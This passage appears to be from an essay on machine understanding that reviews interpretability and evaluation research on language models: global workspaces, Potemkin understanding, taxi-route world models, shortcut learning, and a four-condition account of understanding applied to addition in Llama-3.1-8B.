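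Gurnee and colleagues developed a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in Claude. A Jacobian records how much each output of a function would change if each input changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages these effects over many contexts to show which concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it finds the J-space. They report that the model can describe what is in the J-space, and can bring concepts into it and hold them there. The J-space also carries intermediate reasoning steps that the model does not write down, and passes them to many other computations. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of middle layers.

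Most of the model's processing apparently stays outside this space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes the same point about people, whose brains adjust their posture and breathing without their noticing. The fielder's response to her angle of gaze would be another example. If the parallel holds, a language model can report some of what guides it while the rest is tacit, and the two paths Haiku uses to add might well be tacit. That would help explain why Haiku falsely says it carries the one, but the Haiku study did not use the lens.

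The lens picks out representations that the model is ready to express, so it is not very surprising that the model can report them. It is more informative that many other computations use them, because the method does not guarantee that. The work also needs more checking by outsiders. Anthropic was studying its own model, and although it invited commentaries, Dehaene and Naccache had exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the report was still changing. They also helped to develop the theory, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, so they are hardly neutral about it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a start. It also says that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

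A shared workspace would be evidence against the idea that a large model is a collection of disconnected tricks, because one mechanism could work out a result and another could use it for a different purpose. This coordination would make the model better organised, but it would not by itself provide the unity that the scientific ideal requires. Each mechanism could still work by a different rule, so the model's competence could still be piecemeal.

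A workspace also doesn't ensure that the right pieces are combined. If the theory is correct, people have a workspace too, yet the coconut seller wrote down 200 as the answer to a problem he could solve correctly in his head.

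## Judging understanding from performance

If a pupil can explain clearly why you carry a one, her teacher will expect her to get most sums right and to notice when someone else forgets to carry. The teacher has tested one ability and inferred two others. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference is usually safe with people, because such abilities tend to go together in them, but much less safe with a language model, which may use a different mechanism for each. If they are right, the same explanation would be good evidence that a pupil can add but poor evidence that a model can.

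### Whether people's abilities go together

Queloz and Beckmann give no data for the human half of this claim, although some exists. In 2001 Bethany Rittle-Johnson, Robert Siegler and Martha Alibali reported that children who started with a better understanding of decimal fractions gained more skill at placing them on a number line, and that those who gained more skill then improved more in their understanding. But skill and understanding are only loosely linked. In 2010 Darcy Hallett, Terezinha Nunes and Peter Bryant found that some children were better at the procedures for fractions than at the ideas behind them, while others were better at the ideas.

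Skills that people learn through practice do not fit the claim well. Hardly any of the ballplayers Reed and colleagues questioned could explain how they catch a ball, and the coconut seller, who was good at working out prices, did not notice that his written answer was wrong.

So the teacher's inference probably works best for what people learn at school, perhaps because teachers ask for answers and explanations in the same lessons. If teaching creates much of the link between answering and explaining in people, developers may be able to create it in models too.

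### Correct definitions and wrong uses

The most direct evidence about models comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin with the question of why short exams work on people. A concept such as the haiku divides poems into those that are haiku and those that are not. Let *f* be the way someone divides them and *c* the correct way. A set of questions *S* is a good test for people if, for every *f* that a person might have,

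*f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *c*

Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest such set a keystone. It can be very small, because people misunderstand things in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. But a model might define the haiku correctly and then write lines of four, nine and six syllables. Asking for the definition would then be a bad test of the model's understanding, even if it is a good test of a person's.

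To find out whether this happens, they asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time.

| Task after a correct definition | Wrong answers, all models (per cent) | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
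| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28 | 24 | 33 |
| Produce an example | 40 | 23 | 62 |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40 | 29 | 52 |

(The published figure for the first task is 55 per cent, because they doubled the error rate to make guessing score 100.)

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it ended the third line with "soft", which should have rhymed with "out" in the first. It answered that the two words do not rhyme when asked whether they did.

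Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the correct definitions give only an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that GPT-4o did have two of the abilities that make up understanding, because it could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the failed rhyme, but that these abilities did not control what it wrote.

Another of the experiments gives this reply some support. The researchers asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. About 11 per cent of the time, a model's answer contradicted what it had been asked to produce. In each of these cases the model must have got one of the two tasks right, so the models were not simply applying one mistaken idea consistently. However, a model that guessed its answers would also contradict itself, and nobody looked inside these models to find the cause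 of the contradictions.

It is also unclear how much the models differed from people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not give people the same test. Being able to define a concept does not always show that a person understands it, either. Most of the students John Clement tested after a mechanics course got the forces on a tossed coin wrong, though they could presumably state Newton's laws. A teacher might therefore ask a pupil to use a concept a few times as well as define it. When Mancoridis and colleagues added this requirement to their test, the test became only slightly better at predicting how models would do on further questions.

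All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The two newest, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and contradicted themselves only about 2 per cent of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 still got 39 per cent of its examples and 52 per cent of its edits wrong, so a model can become more consistent without becoming much better at using the concepts it can define.

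### The taxi model's map

People also draw conclusions from failure. Someone who keeps suggesting streets that don't exist probably doesn't know the city. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew a similar conclusion about neural networks they had trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east", and the networks learned to predict the next turn without being given a map. The most successful network was trained on random routes, and its next turn was legal about 99 per cent of the time.

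Making legal turns is, by itself, only weak evidence that a program has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are hardly ever full.

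So the researchers devised harder tests. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, but the network often accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. When the researchers drew the streets that its routes implied, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they forced the network to take the legal turn it ranked lowest three-quarters of the time, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid. They concluded that its map of the city was incoherent.

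Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same network and found a good map in them. From these they could tell which corner the taxi had reached, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of corners. They then replaced the activations with those for a different corner next to the same destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the correct turn for the new corner. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when they used a random corner instead.

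The network represented the streets too, though less clearly. When the researchers put in the activations for a corner and then a turn, the activations for the correct next corner rose more than any others for 77 per cent of streets. The network also had a kind of compass that registered the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

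They traced the errors to the way the network keeps track of the taxi's position. It represents more than 4,500 corners in a small part of its activations, so the patterns for different corners overlap. In training, the typical ride started nine moves from its destination, but in the test that produced the strange map the typical distance was 32. After many moves, with the destination still far off, the signal for the taxi's position became weak, and the pattern for a different corner could become stronger. The network then sometimes chose a turn that was legal at that other corner and illegal where the taxi was. (Many such slips did no harm, because corners with the same legal turns have similar patterns.)

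This also casts doubt on what the two-route test measures. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations after both routes indicated the same, correct corner. The network still failed the test in 94 of those pairs, apparently because the continuations led into long, difficult rides.

Vafa and colleagues considered whether a few mistakes could have spoiled a good map. They took correct routes, added random errors at the network's error rate, and got a map much closer to the real one. But these random errors matched the network's only in frequency. The network's errors clustered in certain kinds of ride and often came from confusing particular corners.

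The new account doesn't explain everything. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but success on the detour test rose only from 63 to 72 per cent. The original networks may also have had too little training. They went through the data only once, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on this task generally keeps improving after a single pass. Queloz and Beckmann are also two of the three authors who found the map, so their taxi example is not independent support for their theory.

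Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they were asking a different question. They define a network as recovering the map only if the routes it can produce are exactly the legal ones, and this network doesn't meet that definition, whatever is inside it. The definition is reasonable for someone who wants directions, but it does not support the claim that the network has no coherent map inside it.

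Their conclusion seems right about two other networks, which learned from shortest or nearly shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 13 and 17 per cent of the corners from these networks. Behaviour had already strongly suggested the difference, since detours at only one turn in ten ruined nearly all of these two networks' routes and almost none of the other's. Testing how a system copes with a change is therefore still worthwhile, but errors alone don't show that the system has learned nothing sound.

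### Success for the wrong reason

A good score can mislead too. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It did so reliably, but partly by relying on actors' names. Some names appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones, and components of the model used the name to shift the classification before the model had processed the rest of the review. Replacing the name with one from the other group often reversed the classification, though the reviewer's opinion was the same.

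The researchers had planted this clue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes how they turned real reviews into templates by replacing the actors' names with gaps, then filled the gaps with actors they had chosen. The experiment shows that a model can score well for a bad reason, but it doesn't show how often that happens when nobody plants a clue.

A person or machine can also predict well without the right explanation, or have the right explanation and predict badly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports tests in which AI systems tried to work out the laws of invented worlds. In five trials with an unusual law of air resistance, all five systems predicted well enough to pass, but only one found the right exponent. In five trials with an altered law of gravity, four got close to the right exponent, but only one passed the test of long-range prediction. Even with the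 right law, long-range predictions can fail because small errors add up. If the predicted length of a planet's year is 1 per cent too long, the prediction will put the planet on the wrong side of its sun after 50 orbits. The study was unfinished and had only 20 graded trials in these altered worlds, so its success rates are weak evidence.

### Four conditions for machine understanding

Queloz and Beckmann propose judging a model by what produces its answers. A doctor who gets an unexpected diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it, and the model's past scores may not help if the case is unusual. She needs to know whether the diagnosis comes from what Queloz and Beckmann call sound circuitry. These are internal parts that mirror, approximately and not by accident, the dependences that matter for the task, and that would usually produce the right answer if they controlled the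 output.

A model understands what it is doing in a particular case, on their account, if sound circuitry is

1. present in the model,
2. recruited, meaning that the case activates it,
3. correctly applied to the case, and
4. in control of the answer.

One of their examples is a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and severe pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which is a good answer because her symptoms suggest pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect sight. The researchers hadn't mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the model's feature for it was active and helped to activate features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model's answer changed to loss of appetite, which suggests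 a problem with the bile ducts. All four conditions seem to hold in this example, but it covers only one question about one patient.

A model can give the same wrong answer whichever of the conditions it fails. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its sound circuitry is) from its *hold* (how reliably that circuitry is applied correctly and controls the answer). The taxi network's understanding of Manhattan was deep but had a weak hold. A model without depth needs to learn more about the subject, while one with a weak hold may only need to make better use of what it has learned.

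Some evidence suggests that hold can change while depth stays the same. Daking Rai and colleagues found language models that failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to almost 100 per cent. In a 2026 study, Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it was made from. The original model already contained moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. A simple program that chose when to trigger each move closed most of the performance gap between the two models.

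Queloz and Beckmann also name two mistakes in reasoning about what researchers find inside a model. The first, the *localisation fallacy*, is to find a sound circuit that handles some cases, see that it is idle in others, and conclude that nothing sound is at work in those. A second circuit may be doing the same job there. In one study, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task on its own, discouraging each search from reusing earlier finds. They kept finding new sets, and no single connection was indispensable.

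The second is the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*, concluding that a model does not understand something because it uses a simple shortcut. A teacher may rightly doubt the understanding of a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more". But a model may combine several rough methods that correct one another's errors, like the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. This may also fail, as with the actors' names, so someone still has to check whether the methods correct one another.

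The distinction between depth and hold could be used to excuse any failure. If every failure can be put down to hold, none counts against the claim that a model understands, just as no mistake counts against a speaker's grammar if every mistake is put down to performance. Researchers can avoid this by looking for sound circuitry, and they may find almost none, as in the taxi networks trained on short routes. Nobody can search the largest models completely, so failing to find sound circuitry in one is weak evidence that it has none.

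### Whether the conditions suit people

People seem to fail in the same ways as models do.

| What goes wrong | In a machine | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sound is present | The taxi networks trained on short routes had little of a map | A student recites a law without knowing what it means |
| It is present but idle | Some arithmetic mechanisms respond only to certain numbers | The coconut seller did not use his market method on paper |
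| It is active but misapplied | The taxi network mistook one corner for another | Someone who knows a city well comes out of a station and mistakes which street she is on |
| Something else outweighs it | GPT-2's sense of what is plausible overrode its circuit for syllogisms | People accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions |
| There is too little time | A model does worse when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning | Scientists accepted more bad explanations when they had to hurry |

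The table also explains why we forgive people some failures. We would still say that the woman outside the station knows the city. Her mental map is good, but she has started from the wrong place on it and will realise this at the next corner.

But most of the right-hand column is guesswork about mechanisms, because psychologists can usually only give people more time, a pencil or a hint, and see whether they improve. The same methods work on models, and people outside the companies that build the models often have no others.

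The conditions may also be too easy to meet. A pocket calculator has sound circuitry for addition, which every sum activates and which always controls the answer, yet few people would say it understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann want the word "understanding" to indicate when to trust a machine, and we do trust calculators. But people sometimes trust things that don't understand what they are doing, and understanding seems to involve more than being reliable for a good reason. Someone who can add can usually do other things with addition too, and this is part of what the calculator lacks, though the account treats it as optional.

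### Does this model understand addition?

The claim that Llama-3.1-8B understands addition is a good test case because Feucht and colleagues found so much of the mechanism. The first step is to narrow the claim. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying the exact system and fitting the claim to the evidence. Here the system is the model by itself, answering immediately without written working, and the task is to add two whole numbers, including sums posed as questions about months, weekdays or hours.

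The model got about 95 per cent of ordinary sums right. A look-up table could do that too, so the small group of neurons that does most of the adding is better evidence of understanding. The model uses the same group for numbers and months, which shows that it has a sound mechanism for adding and uses it on different kinds of problem. The group largely controls the answer, but the model still got about a quarter of ordinary sums right without it.

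The evidence also covers only part of how the model adds. According to Queloz and Beckmann, the adder works with remainders after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of these numbers divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 leave the same remainder for each. The adder can therefore determine only the last two digits of a sum, and something else has to supply the hundreds. That might be why the model sometimes answered 114 in experiments where 14 was expected.

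The evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has a general method for finding the last two digits of a sum, that it uses this method for several kinds of question, and that the method usually determines its answer. This counts as understanding within that range under Freeborn's definition and under Queloz and Beckmann's. Hills also requires an ability to explain, so it is not enough under her definition. The finding comes from one study of one fairly small model, and it does not account for the 5 per cent of sums that the model got wrong.

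If a ten-year-old got 95 per cent on a set of sums, her teacher would probably also trust her to explain carrying and to find the mistake in a friend's work. A model with the same score needs separate tests of those abilities. Someone who wants it to mark homework should test it on work that contains wrong answers, because its own correct sums are poor evidence that it would notice mistakes.
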